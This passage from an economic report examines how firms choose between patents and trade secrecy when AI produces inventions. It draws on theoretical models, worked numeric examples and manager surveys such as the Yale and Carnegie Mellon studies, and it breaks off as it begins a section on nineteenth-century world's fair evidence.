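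When both firms have the invention and keep it secret, they compete with equal costs and neither gains an advantage. In Mosel's model, if both apply for a patent, each has an even chance of getting it, and the average profit from winning and losing is higher than the profit from competing on equal terms. The benefit of patenting grows with the size of the invention, while the cost stays the same. If patents are strong, firms therefore keep small inventions secret and patent large ones, which is the reverse of Anton and Yao's prediction. If patents are weak, firms patent only medium-sized inventions, because small ones do not justify the cost and patenting large ones would disclose too much.

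How strong a patent must be depends on how likely the rival is to succeed. Leaving out patenting costs, Mosel's formula implies that a firm patents even the largest inventions only if:

- expected damages are about 96 percent of the copier's revenue, when the rival has a 10 percent chance of making the same invention;
- expected damages are 75 percent, when the rival's chance is 50 percent;
- expected damages are 25 percent, when the rival's chance is 90 percent.

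These figures are high partly because the model assumes that a patent reveals everything and a secret never leaks. The direction matters more than the exact numbers. Competitors who give similar problems to similar AI systems should arrive at the same inventions more often, which is a reason to patent. AI could therefore push firms towards secrecy by making patents doubtful, and towards patents by making simultaneous invention common. The second effect disappears if no firm can patent what the systems produce. But if a firm cannot name a human inventor and its competitor can, the competitor may be able to patent the invention. The American defence for prior commercial use would then help the firm only if it had started using the invention commercially early enough.

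Mosel tested the predictions on answers from several thousand European firms with fewer than 50 employees, covering 2002 to 2004. Firms whose innovations were new to the market applied for patents more often than firms whose innovations were new only to the firm. When Mosel measured an innovation's size by its share of turnover, patenting first rose with size and then fell, as the model predicts for weak patents. This pattern was clear in Spain, but in Germany, where property rights were stronger, patenting mostly rose with size.

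Mosel's finding is decent evidence that small product makers do not hide everything important, but it has little bearing on Anton and Yao's claim. Mosel had to leave out process innovations, the only kind Anton and Yao's model covers, because the survey did not measure their size. The data also did not show whether firms without a patent were keeping a secret. And even a modest invention can account for most of a small firm's turnover if the firm sells little else.

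### Several technologies in one product

In the models so far, the firm has one invention to protect. Most products contain several, and a firm can patent some and hide others, as the coating company does with its coating and its schedule. *Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017) models this case, in which a competitor must invent around every patented technology and reverse engineer every secret one before it can sell a rival product. The firm patents the technologies for which a patent works much better than secrecy, and stops when the extra protection is no longer worth the extra cost.

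Suppose a competitor has a 30 percent chance of getting around a patent on the coating, and a 90 percent chance of working out the coating if the company keeps it secret. For the schedule, the chances are 80 percent with a patent and 20 percent with secrecy. If the company patents the coating and hides the schedule, the competitor has to succeed at both, and the chance of that is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent. The chance would be 24 percent if the company patented both and 18 percent if it hid both.

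Suppose next that the patent on the coating becomes so doubtful that competitors get around it 90 percent of the time. The company's chance of staying the only producer falls from 94 to 82 percent. If the coating needed no special schedule, the chance would have fallen from 70 to 10 percent. A secret process partly insures a product against the loss of its patent. The calculation assumes that a competitor who gets around the patent is no more likely to work out the schedule. This may overstate the company's chance if the competitor has an AI system that is good at both.

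Png uses the model to examine the effects of stronger trade secret law. Firms patent fewer of the technologies in each product, but they also bring more products to market because more are profitable. Each new product contains some patented technology, so the total number of patents can fall or rise. Png's estimates from American state laws, which show a large early drop in patenting and smaller ones later, are therefore compatible with more innovation. Weaker patents should affect the same two decisions. Firms would keep more of each product's technology secret and drop some products altogether, and a patent count cannot separate these two responses.

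### Selling an idea without giving it away

The coating company uses its own schedule, so it can profit from the schedule without showing it to anyone. A small firm that designs furnace schedules with AI but owns no furnace has to sell them. The economist Kenneth Arrow explained in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) why this is difficult. A buyer will not pay for an idea without checking that it is good, but has little reason to pay after seeing it. Arora and Ceccagnoli point out that a patent can solve this problem by letting the inventor disclose the idea without fear of imitation.

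Without a patent, the seller can ask a manufacturer to sign a confidentiality agreement before revealing the method. The manufacturer may refuse because it fears being sued later over something its own engineers were already working on. The seller could also show results and hide the method, for instance by sending back blades that have survived a test.

Competition between buyers can also help an inventor who has no patent. Hall and colleagues describe a 1994 model by Anton and Yao in which such an inventor deals with two large rivals, each willing to pay for exclusive use of the idea. The inventor can reveal it to one firm and still be paid, because that firm would lose its monopoly if the inventor told the other. This works only if the inventor can credibly threaten to tell the other firm, and if at least two firms could use the idea.

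If AI output loses patent protection, specialist firms that earn their income by selling inventions should suffer more than manufacturers that use their own inventions. Some specialists would probably sell themselves to a manufacturer or start making products. The same amount of inventing might go on inside larger companies, and the change would not show up in figures for total research spending.

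### Works that have to be published

Secrecy is even harder for a novelist, because nobody can sell a novel, a song or a picture to the public without revealing the work itself. In the simple calculation, h is so large that π/(r + h) is close to zero, so the owner chooses even a very doubtful legal right over secrecy.

The prediction that firms will turn to secrecy does not apply to published works, which cannot be kept secret. If a picture has no human author and so no copyright, its publisher can try to be first to market, attach a trusted brand, or sell access under a contract that forbids copying. Such a contract does not bind someone who finds a copy without having agreed to it.

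Software is an exception among copyrighted works. Hall and colleagues note that companies publish programs as executable code and keep the source code secret. Copyright and secrecy both protect the same program, so a company that loses the copyright still has the secret.

### What secrecy costs everyone else

A firm that moves its process from a patent to a secret may lose nothing, as in the first calculation, while others lose a good deal. *The Reward and Contract Theories of Patents* (Klein, 2021) distinguishes two justifications for patents: they reward firms for investing in research, and they put technical information into the public domain. Secrecy can also reward firms for their research, but it keeps the information from the public.

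One disadvantage of secrecy is duplicated work. If five competitors each spend $1.5 million to find a furnace schedule that already exists, they spend $7.5 million in total without adding to what is known. Hall and colleagues describe a model by Denicolò and Franzoni in which patents benefit society mainly by preventing this duplication.

Friedman and colleagues (1991) think the point is less clear-cut, because patents also cause waste. The first inventor gets the whole reward even if the next is only a day behind, so firms race and spend too much to be first. The waste is worst when the cost of making an invention is falling quickly, since society would do better to wait. Firms that rely on secrecy have less reason to hurry when costs are falling, because rivals will soon make the invention independently and the secret is worth less. The argument suits a period in which AI makes research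 cheaper every year, but it assumes that delay does little harm, which would be a poor assumption for a vaccine.

Secrecy also blocks learning. In a model by Erkal, also described by Hall and colleagues, inventors build on each other's work. If the first inventor keeps an invention secret, later inventors know less and have to repeat the work before they can build on it. Cheaper research makes this repetition less expensive, but it does not help an engineer who never learns that a better schedule exists.

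Cugno and Ottoz reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, society is better off without patents because firms can license their secrets, which saves others from repeating the work, and because many secrets come out before the 20 years a patent would last. But the model assumes that inventions occur whether or not anyone expects to profit from them. Hall and colleagues therefore question how far it applies, since the main argument for patents is that they encourage research. Licensing secrets also has to overcome Arrow's problem, which is that buyers can't judge what a secret is worth until they learn it, and then they no longer need to pay for it.

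All these models assume that people learn from patents. Hall and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 22,000 inventors in 23 countries estimated how much time the information in patents had saved them on a particular invention. The median was about 6 hours overall, 36 hours in organic chemistry and one hour in digital communication. On those figures, secrecy would delay later inventors little in most fields and somewhat more in chemistry, where patents also matter most to the firms that own them. But the survey covered only inventions that were made, so it could not count those that were never made because an earlier invention that would have prompted them was kept secret.

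## Economic models in which AI does the innovating

The models described so far start with a firm that already has an invention and must decide how to protect it, and they leave out how the firm made it. When the law requires a human contribution, however, a firm that leaves its research to AI saves money but lowers its chance of getting protection. A few economists have begun to model this trade-off. Others ask whether society still needs patents on inventions that cost almost nothing to make.

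### Hiring people to win protection

In *Intellectual Property Protection for AI-Generated Output*, Döttling, Emery and Zhao (2026) model a firm that chooses between AI and human talent when it invests in an innovation. The office that grants protection sees only a noisy signal of how much people contributed, so it mistakenly grants protection to some AI output and denies it to some human work.

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice works. Suppose a result earns $10 million with protection and $1 million without it. Human researchers cost $6 million and AI costs $2 million. A careful office protects 90 percent of human results and 30 percent of AI results, while a careless one protects 80 and 40 percent. The firm's expected profits, in millions of dollars, are:

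| | With human researchers | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Careful office, AI costs $2 million | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Careless office, AI costs $2 million | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Careful office, AI costs $0.5 million | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| No protection for anyone, AI costs $2 million | −5.0 | −1.0 |
| No protection for anyone, AI costs $0.5 million | −5.0 | 0.5 |

The firm hires people when this condition holds:

(difference in the chance of protection) × (what protection adds to the result's value) > extra cost of people

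If the office is careful and AI costs $2 million, the left side is 0.6 × $9 million, or $5.4 million, and the right side is $4 million. The left side is larger, so the firm hires people even though AI would do the same work for a third of the price. Döttling and colleagues say that the intellectual property system can "kill" AI use in this way. If the office is careless, the left side falls to $3.6 million and the firm switches to AI.

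Cheap AI can also make intellectual property protection unnecessary. Nobody does the research without protection when AI costs $2 million, but at $0.5 million the firm profits even if competitors copy the result. Society can then have the innovation without granting exclusivity.

There may still be a reason to keep the rules. *AI, Innovation, and the Fight Over Intellectual Property* (2026), a summary from Purdue University's Daniels School of Business, mentions the joy of creativity, the dignity of work and the knowledge that spreads when people take part in research. If society values these, protection reserved for human work becomes a subsidy for employing people firms no longer need, which buyers pay for through higher prices. In the example, the firm would spend $5.5 million more than the innovation requires. If the aim is to spread knowledge, grants for training researchers might achieve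 it more cheaply.

All of this depends on how well the office can tell human work from AI work. The American patent office barely tries, since it takes the named inventors at their word. If it protected 90 percent of both kinds of result, the firm in the example would earn $7.1 million with AI and $3.1 million with people. Only a lawsuit would then reveal whether AI did the work, and most patents never reach court. The Copyright Office does ask applicants about AI, but *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, a law review article, points out that producers have a financial reason to conceal AI's role, because they could lose the copyright if they disclosed it.

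De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2023), in *AI-Generated Inventions*, expect patent applicants to disguise AI's role if the law treats AI inventions worse than others. They cite the US patent office's decision in 2000 to give business method patents a second review, which led applicants to word their applications so that they would not count as business methods. Applicants therefore create some of the noise in the signal of AI use, and they have most reason to do so when protection is most valuable. This makes it harder for strict rules to end AI use than a model with a fixed amount of noise would suggest.

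### Buyers who cannot tell the difference

Customers may not be able to recognise AI work either. According to the Daniels School of Business, consumers consistently prefer human-made art, music and books to AI output, even when they cannot tell the difference. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) cites 2025 figures from the streaming service Deezer and the pollster Ipsos showing that over a third of the music uploaded each day to one large service is entirely AI-made, and that most listeners cannot distinguish it from human music.

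Suppose readers would pay $20 for a novel they knew a person had written and $8 for one by an AI system. If half the novels on sale come from each source and readers can't tell them apart, they will pay about $14. A publisher that needs $16 a copy to pay its novelist will leave the market. The share of human novels then falls, readers offer less, and the next publisher leaves. Economists call this adverse selection. The standard example is the used-car market, where buyers who can't spot a bad car, or "lemon", won't pay full price for a good one. In the business school's summary, the AI version is a "market for artificial lemons".

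In the model, protection can reduce this discount in two ways. First, refusing protection to firms that rely heavily on AI keeps them out of the market if they would lose money without it. Second, buyers who know that protection depends on human involvement expect more of that involvement and pay more, which makes it worthwhile for firms to hire people and so confirms the buyers' expectations. The grant itself can also certify human involvement if buyers see the decision.

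Neither route looks very reliable for novels and songs. A song that costs a few cents to generate may be worth uploading without copyright, and the Deezer figures suggest that many people think so. Copyright also arises without a grant, so readers have no official decision to consult. Patent offices publish their decisions, but turbine operators hardly care who invented the coating. Readers who want to know who created a work could rely on an independently verified label, which would require no change in copyright.

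The Daniels School of Business expects copyright and patents to develop differently. People value human involvement in creative work and will pay for it, which favours strict copyright rules that might eliminate AI use in creative fields. For inventions, quality probably matters more than human involvement. As AI improves, firms may need patents less, and the patent system could become obsolete.

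### Adding secrecy to the model

In the business school's summary of Döttling and colleagues' paper, a firm without protection may be unable to stop competitors from copying. Neither the summary nor the paper's abstract mentions secrecy. This omission hardly matters for a song, but it does for a furnace schedule, which a firm would most likely keep secret.

In the example where the office is careful and AI costs $2 million, the firm might also be able to keep its result secret instead of applying for a patent. If the secret is worth $6 million, the firm earns $4 million by using AI and keeping the result secret, compared with $3.1 million by hiring people and applying for a patent. It chooses AI and secrecy whenever the secret is worth more than $5.1 million. If the result is a product that competitors can analyse, the secret may be worth only $1 million, the same as an unprotected result,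 and the firm still hires people.

A strict rule would therefore end AI use mainly in work on visible products. In process research, firms would keep using AI but stop publishing the results. The cost of AI would also not have to fall as far before the firm innovates without a patent. It would have to fall below $6 million if the secret is worth $6 million, compared with $1 million if secrecy is impossible. A subsidy for human involvement in process research would have to be larger, because the firm's alternative to the subsidised patent is a profitable secret.

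Economists do not yet appear to have published a model that combines AI, patents and secrecy. The closest recent work, Boot and Vladimirov's *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (2025), leaves out AI. In their model, patenting improvements to existing technologies makes it easier for firms to cooperate on those technologies. Cooperation raises firms' profits but weakens their commitment to disruptive technologies, and some firms use secrecy to strengthen that commitment. When patents reveal more, some firms therefore patent more and others turn to secrecy, depending on how attractive their prospects are. If the same holds for AI inventions, average patenting could change little even if many firms change their behaviour.

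### Copyright and the supply of training material

The firm in Döttling and colleagues' model compares the price of AI with the price of human talent, and the price of AI may depend on copyright. AI companies train their systems on human work, so if copyright protection for AI output leads creators to stop working by hand, there is less new work to train on. *Generative AI and Copyright* (Yang and Zhang, 2024, revised December 2025) models this connection.

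In this model, a regulator sets how much copyright protection AI output gets, as a fraction of what human work gets, and how much an AI company must pay creators for training on their work. Under generous "fair use", the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, the company pays nothing. Creators of differing skill then decide whether to work by hand, use the company's AI tool or produce nothing. In the first of two periods, the company decides how much human work to acquire for training, which determines how good its tool is in the second.

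In the model, the most skilled creators work by hand, those in the middle use AI, and the least skilled produce nothing. In an invented example that follows this pattern, illustrators have a skill s, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A picture made by hand costs $40 to make and earns $100 × s. A picture made with AI costs $10 and earns $60 × s under full copyright. The top 25 percent of illustrators then work by hand and the next 58 percent use AI. If weaker copyright halves what AI pictures earn, 57 percent work by hand and only 10 percent use AI. The public gets fewer pictures, since 67 percent of illustrators produce one instead of 83 percent, but the AI company has more than twice as many handmade pictures to train on.

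Whether the company needs those pictures depends on how much older material it has. Yang and Zhang find that when older material is abundant, generous fair use improves the tool and benefits society, however strongly copyright protects AI output. Stronger copyright for AI output always benefits creators. It can help or hurt consumers, because creators produce more works but also keep more of each work's value.

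Where older material is scarce, decisions about fair use and about copyright in AI output depend on each other. Generous fair use still helps AI development and society if AI output gets little copyright, probably because many creators keep working by hand anyway. It harms both if AI output gets strong copyright, because creators then have less reason to work by hand and receive no payment for training to make up for it. A government that cares most about AI development should therefore make AI companies pay more for training material than a government that cares most about consumers should.

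In the model, only human work improves the tool, although Yang and Zhang report that their main results hold as long as human work is more useful than AI output. This condition is more plausible for novels than for code, because a computer can test whether AI-written code runs and developers can train on what passes. Code also differs from novels because its owner can hide it. If a software company responds to weak copyright by guarding its source code more closely, it also withholds that code from outside AI developers, and the model leaves out this loss.

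Copyright appears to affect the value of AI output. Yang and Zhang cite a 2025 study by Li and others, which found that prices for AI art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32 percent after an American district court held that such art could not be copyrighted. A fall of that size suggests that buyers had been paying partly for exclusivity, at least in a market where secrecy cannot substitute for copyright. It is weak evidence that fewer people made AI art, because a project that costs almost nothing can remain profitable at two-thirds of the price.

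### What stays expensive when inventing is cheap

The prediction that patents will become obsolete assumes that every part of innovation becomes cheap. The business school's example of a firm at risk is a drug company that develops a vaccine with AI, but designing a vaccine is only the first expense in developing one.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, Cuntz, Fink and Stamm (2024), economists at WIPO and the Swiss patent office, imagine that AI replaces human inventors entirely and that its inventions cannot be patented. Firms would still have to pay for equipment before the invention and for development after it. If innovation consisted only of having the idea, nothing would be lost, because ideas would be free. Lawyers ask whether a person contributed enough to the invention, so a firm can lose its patent even when innovation still takes a lot of money and labour,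 which is the economic reason it needs one.

Cuntz and colleagues think total costs are unlikely to fall far enough to remove the need for some way of keeping competitors out. They cite a study in which research that adopted deep learning became more capital-intensive, and they note that companies' research spending was still rising. The spending figures come from a 2022 report, so they predate most of the AI systems firms now use, but the argument about costs after the invention does not depend on them.

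De Rassenfosse and colleagues go further and assume a machine that invents by itself at no cost. Its builder would still need a reward, and they cannot say whether a patent on the machine would be enough. If it would, patents on the machine's inventions would be a windfall. If it would not, the machine might never be built. They find a stronger case for patents in the cost of bringing an invention to market, because a firm will hesitate to pay that cost if every competitor can sell the invention too.

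Their main evidence comes from inventions that the American government paid for. Before 1980 the government usually kept the patents and licensed them only non-exclusively. Companies had licensed fewer than 5 percent of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25 to 30 percent of those the government had let companies keep. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 then allowed universities to patent such inventions and license them exclusively, and university patenting and licensing income rose. The comparison of licensing rates probably overstates the effect of exclusivity, since companies would have asked to keep the most promising-looking inventions. The growth of biotechnology in the same years would have increased university patenting even under the old rules.

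The argument also depends on which costs a copier avoids and which it has to pay as well. De Rassenfosse and colleagues count safety testing, distribution and scaling up production all as commercialisation costs. Suppose AI cuts the cost of inventing the turbine coating to $300,000, while engine tests cost $4 million and setting up production costs $3 million. A competitor that copies the coating skips the invention and, if it can rely on the coating's published success, the tests, but it still has to set up production. If it skips both, the original company has spent $4.3 million more than the competitor, out of a total of $7.3 million. If the original company keeps its furnace schedule secret, the competitor may have to ruin many blades to work it out, which would narrow the gap.

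Exclusivity therefore matters most when firms spend their money on finding out whether a product works and everyone can see the result. Medicines are the clearest case because clinical trials are expensive. When firms spend the money on learning how to manufacture a product, secrecy can provide much of the protection a patent would. In *Patents after the Invention Machine*, de Rassenfosse (2026) likewise singles out pharmaceuticals and biotechnology as industries that still need incentives preserved, and warns that in other industries, patents on cheap AI inventions may reward firms for ideas that would have appeared anyway.

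### Selling what the machine invents

Someone who owns an invention machine but no factory has to sell its inventions, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues see this as another reason to allow patents. Selling an unpatented idea is an old problem, but they add that secrecy also makes buyers harder to find. Manufacturers can search published patents for something they need, but only the owner of a secret knows there is anything to sell. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite evidence that licensing deals came sooner once the United States began publishing patent applications 18 months after filing rather than when the patent was granted.

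Only about 12 to 16 percent of American patents change hands during their lifetime, so for most inventions this benefit is small today. De Rassenfosse and colleagues speculate that it will grow, because building an invention machine takes different skills from making and marketing products, and firms may specialise in one or the other. But the machine's owner could sell access to the machine instead of selling inventions. A manufacturer would enter its own problem, receive the answer privately and keep it secret, so nobody would have to market an unpatented idea.

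De Rassenfosse and colleagues conclude that there is an "uneasy case" for allowing patents on AI inventions. Even if legislators allowed these patents, fewer inventions might qualify. An invention can be patented only if it would not have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. Once examiners assume that such a person has AI, more inventions will count as obvious, including those that people made without it.

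A firm that hires people to win a patent could then lose the patent anyway. In the example with the $10 million result, suppose this stricter test cuts the share of results that are protected to 50 percent for human work and 10 percent for AI work. If using AI costs $2 million, the firm would expect to lose $0.5 million by hiring people and $0.1 million by using AI. It would do the research only if it could keep the result secret and the secret was worth more than $2 million.

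## What firms say in surveys about patents and secrecy

In the models, a firm's choice depends on how well a patent, a secret or a head start would keep competitors away. Since the 1980s, economists have asked research managers how well each of these works, and the managers usually rank patents near the bottom. But the few companies that hold patents do most of the research in the United States, so the low rankings do not prove that weaker patents would be harmless.

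### Products and processes

The first of the large American surveys, run from Yale University in 1983, covered 650 research managers in 130 manufacturing industries. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked them to rate ways of protecting a new product or process from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The managers described what was typical in their industry, so they did not have to reveal their own firm's policy.

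In 1994 Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, put a more concrete question to the heads of manufacturers' laboratories, in what economists call the Carnegie Mellon survey. They asked for what percentage of innovations in the previous three years each method had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage, and analysed 1,165 replies. The average answers to the two surveys were:

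| | Yale, products (1–7) | Yale, processes (1–7) | Carnegie Mellon, products | Carnegie Mellon, processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Being first (lead time) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Learning from experience | 5.1 | 5.0 | not asked | not asked |
| Manufacturing ability | not asked | not asked | 46% | 43% |

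Firms in both surveys rated patents last among the ways to protect processes. In the Yale survey, they rated secrecy higher for processes than for products. Processes are easier to hide, and Levin and colleagues add that firms want customers to see a new product.

Between 1983 and 1994, secrecy rose from last place to near the top of firms' ratings for products. Cohen and colleagues compared the 33 industries that appeared in both surveys, leaving out the smaller firms in their own sample. Secrecy was among the top two methods for products in none of these industries in 1983 and in 24 of them in 1994. Product patents rose too, from the top two in seven industries to the top two in 12. Secrecy rose even though American patents had grown stronger after Congress created the Federal Circuit in 1982 and patent owners began to win more of their lawsuits. Cohen and colleagues do not know why secrecy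 rose, but firms can evidently turn to it for reasons other than weak patents. More secrecy in the years of AI would therefore not by itself prove that doubts about inventorship had caused it.

### Which industries rely on patents

The Carnegie Mellon answers vary a great deal by industry. These are the percentages of innovations that each method effectively protected:

| Industry | Products: patents | Products: secrecy | Processes: patents | Processes: secrecy |
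|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical equipment | 55 | 51 | 34 | 49 |
| Drugs | 50 | 54 | 36 | 68 |
| Special-purpose machinery | 49 | 45 | 29 | 42 |
| Computers | 41 | 44 | 30 | 43 |
| Basic chemicals | 39 | 48 | 30 | 58 |
| Machine tools | 36 | 62 | 18 | 48 |
| Semiconductors | 27 | 60 | 23 | 58 |
| Communications equipment | 26 | 47 | 15 | 35 |
| Food | 18 | 59 | 16 | 56 |

Drugs stood out more in the Yale survey. Drug industry managers rated product patents 6.5 out of 7, compared with 6.1 in organic chemicals, 4.5 in semiconductors, 4.4 in pumps and 3.4 in computers. Of the 18 most heavily sampled industries, only drugs had a majority of managers who rated product patents above every other method.

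The drug laboratories in the later survey rated secrecy slightly above patents, even though a company cannot hide the molecule in a pill. With only 49 laboratories, the gap is too small to mean much. Firms may also keep a compound secret during early research, patent it before launch, and then count both methods as effective. In addition, the percentages are shares of innovations, not of profit. If a patent protects only one of a company's ten new products, patents score 10 percent, even if that product earns nearly all the profit. Among drug firms with sales of at least $500 million, patents ranked first.

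Levin and colleagues think patents work well in chemistry because a molecule is easy to define. A court can check whether a competitor's molecule is identical to the patented one, but it is much harder to decide whether parts of two complicated machines do the same job in substantially the same way. Simple machines such as compressors and power tools ranked just after chemicals, probably for the same reason. Doubts about AI inventorship would reduce this advantage even when a patent defines the molecule precisely.

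Both surveys covered only manufacturers, so neither included software companies. *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2025) uses data on the whole economy that the U.S. Census Bureau collected from 2008 to 2015. It puts software in a broad information technology group with computer hardware, engineering and consulting. In that group, 15 percent of firms called patents at least somewhat important, and 38 percent said the same of trade secrets. The figures were 13 and 31 percent in other manufacturing, and 53 and 63 percent in the life sciences. About eight life science firms valued patents for every ten that valued secrets, compared with about four for every ten in the other two groups.

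More recent official figures put communication equipment ahead of drugs. *Intellectual Property Measures in Context*, from NCSES, the American government's statistics agency for science and engineering, reports that 39 percent of communication equipment makers consider patents very important, compared with 34 percent of pharmaceutical firms. The pharmaceutical figure may be low because a small maker of generic drugs counts as much as a company that develops new ones. The high figure for communication equipment has more to do with how firms use patents.

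### Why firms patent anyway

In the Carnegie Mellon survey, communications equipment makers said patents effectively protected only about a quarter of their new products. But 79 percent of those who explained why they patented products wanted the patents for negotiations, and 74 percent wanted to prevent lawsuits. A telephone contains many patented inventions owned by different companies. A firm with many patents can threaten to countersue any company that sues it, and the two usually end up licensing their patents to each other. Chemical companies more often patent close substitutes for their own inventions, which they don't plan to sell, to stop competitors from selling them.

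Cohen and colleagues point out that even weak or untested patents work as threats, because the holder only needs the right to sue. A company could therefore keep patenting AI-assisted designs even if it doubts the patents would survive in court. If all the companies in an industry have equally doubtful patents, their bargaining positions barely change. Weaker patents should do less damage in such an industry than in drugs, where a company needs its patent to keep copies off the market for years.

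The laboratories also explained why they had not patented the most recent invention they decided to leave unpatented. They could give several reasons:

- 65 percent said competitors could easily invent around a patent.
- 55 percent doubted that they could show the invention was new.
- 47 percent did not want to disclose the information.
- 37 percent mentioned the cost of applying, and 25 percent the cost of defending a patent in court.

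When asked for their single most important reason not to patent an invention, 24 percent of respondents chose disclosure. These firms seem to have been able to patent the invention but preferred to keep it secret. The 32 percent whose main problem was showing novelty may have had little patent protection to give up. The most common reason overall was that competitors can invent around a patent, and AI would strengthen this reason if it helps them find designs just outside the claims.

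### Few firms patent, but they do most of the research

About 95 percent of American firms in the Census data said patents were not important to them. But the firms that do patent, fewer than 2 percent of the total, carry out most business research. In 2023, Mezzanotti and Simcoe estimated that these firms accounted for over 90 percent of it. Their 2025 revision gives 87 percent when they weight the sample to represent all businesses with at least five employees, and 91 percent without the weights.

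The two findings are compatible because most businesses do no research. If the economy consisted of 1,000 firms that together spent $100 million on research, only about 60 would do any, and 14 would obtain patents. Some 950 would say patents are unimportant, which is unsurprising because 940 would have no research to protect. The 14 patenting firms would account for $87 million of the spending.

If patents lost all their force, at least 900 of these firms would carry on as before. But total research would fall by 17 percent if the 14 patenting firms cut theirs by 20 percent, and by less than 2 percent if they cut theirs by 2 percent. The Census figures show how much research firms with some stake in patents do, but not how much they would cut.

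Many of those firms may have only a small stake in patents. Mezzanotti and Simcoe call a company a patenting firm if it filed at least one successful patent application in a five-year period. An aircraft maker that patents a seat hinge and keeps its production methods secret would qualify, and its whole research budget would count toward the 87 percent. That figure therefore doesn't show that patents motivate 87 percent of research. The 95 percent figure isn't a good reason to dismiss patents either, since it gives a restaurant's opinion the same weight as a drug company's.

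The unweighted Census sample gives a better idea of what innovators think, because the Census Bureau deliberately included more firms known to do research. In that sample, 35 percent of firms called patents at least somewhat important, and 52 percent said the same of trade secrets. The share for patents is still lower than the share for trade secrets, but it is far above 5 percent.

### Large and small firms

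Only 3 percent of firms with sales under $10 million told the Census Bureau that patents were at least somewhat important, compared with 34 percent of those with sales over $1 billion. For trade secrets, the figures were 13 and 40 percent. Large firms value both more, but the gap is much wider for patents in relative terms. The gap remained when Mezzanotti and Simcoe compared firms in the same industry with similar research spending. A firm's age made no consistent difference.

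Cost is part of the explanation. In the Carnegie Mellon survey, smaller firms gave the cost of defending a patent as a reason for not applying more often than larger ones did. A large manufacturer can spread that cost over far more sales. If doubts about AI inventorship make lawsuits longer, small firms will probably be the first to give up on patents.

European surveys show a similar difference. Hall and colleagues report that among 2,849 manufacturers that did research in seven European countries in the early 1990s, 17 percent rated secrecy highly for products and 11 percent rated patents highly. For processes, the figures were 20 percent for secrecy and 7 percent for patents. But in surveys of about 600 large firms from the same years, 67 percent rated patents highly for products and 54 percent rated secrecy highly. For processes, 65 percent of these firms rated secrecy highly and 46 percent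 rated patents highly. The surveys may not have used the same scale, so the ranking of patents and secrecy within each survey is more reliable than comparisons of percentages between surveys.

Small firms may still have much to lose. Levin and colleagues surveyed only companies with publicly traded securities and warn that they may have missed what matters to start-ups. A new firm has no sales force to fall back on, and its patents may be the most valuable thing it can sell. Such firms are a tiny share of small businesses, so an average over all small businesses would barely reflect their losses.

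### Firms that use both

Companies that value patents also tend to value secrecy. Hall and colleagues describe a survey of 522 German firms that had each filed at least three European patent applications. Of these, 79 percent rated patents highly and 58 percent rated secrecy highly, so at least 37 percent rated both highly. According to Cohen and colleagues, chemical companies sometimes patent parts of an innovation and keep others secret, as the company with the turbine coating does.

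Mezzanotti and Simcoe found the same pattern in the Census data and infer that firms cannot easily substitute one kind of protection for another. This would count against the prediction of a shift to secrecy, but the inference is weak. A company with a large laboratory has more to protect than a bakery does, so it will value both patents and secrecy more, even if it could easily replace one with the other. To learn whether firms substitute, researchers would have to follow the same firms before and after their patents weakened.

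Survey answers also differ between countries in ways that technology cannot easily explain. Japanese manufacturers who were asked the Carnegie Mellon questions gave much the same answers about product patents as American manufacturers, at 38 percent in Japan and 36 percent in the United States. For secrecy, the figures were 26 percent in Japan and 51 percent in the United States. Cohen and colleagues mention culture as a possible reason.

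### What managers were not asked

The managers rated secrecy while patents were available, and their ratings of secrecy and patents may depend on each other. Suppose the coating company says secrecy protects its furnace schedule very well. That may be true partly because a patent on the coating gives competitors no reason to look for the schedule. If the patent fails, they will start looking and may find it.

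The economist Edwin Mansfield came closer to asking what firms would do without patents. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary of his 1986 study, most firms in most industries said the absence of patents would have made little or no difference to their innovative efforts, with pharmaceuticals the clear exception. Levin and colleagues add that drugs was the only one of his 12 industries where firms considered patents essential for most inventions, and chemicals the only other one where they considered them essential for as many as 30 percent. The firms were answering a hypothetical question, but their answers fit the prediction that drug companies would suffer most.

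All these ratings also come from a time when human engineers did the imitating. Levin and colleagues report that managers in the Yale survey considered independent research the most effective way to learn about a competitor's technology. AI makes such research cheaper, so a head start or a secret may now protect a firm for less time than it did at the time of the surveys.

Official statistics provide a baseline from just before companies began to use generative AI widely. In 2018, 31 percent of firms that did or funded research called patents very important, and 52 percent said the same of trade secrets, according to NCSES's *Importance of types of intellectual property protections to companies*. By 2022, NCSES figures had fallen to 28 percent for patents and about 45 percent for trade secrets, so by this measure firms were not moving towards secrecy.

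NCSES's *Annual Business Survey* (2026), published in August with data for 2023, covers technology and intellectual property. In years when the technology questions include AI, researchers could compare how firms that use AI and similar firms that don't rate patents and secrecy. It would be even more useful to ask firms whether they applied for a patent on a particular AI-assisted invention and, if not, whether they kept it secret, sold it unprotected or dropped the project.

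## What happened where patents were missing or became weaker

The managers who answered these surveys could all apply for patents, but some inventors could not. A few European countries had no patent system for part of the nineteenth century, and between 2010 and 2014 the US Supreme Court narrowed what inventors could patent in software and medical testing. What people did in these cases is better evidence than what managers say they would do, but other factors also influenced what they did.

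### Inventions that nobody patented

Patent records leave out inventions that their owners chose not to patent. The economic historian Petra Moser avoided this problem by using the catalogues of world's fairs. The first fair, the Crystal Palace exhibition in London in 1851, had 17,062 exhibitors. Committees chose exhibits for "novelty and usefulness", whether or not they were patented, and international juries gave awards to the best.

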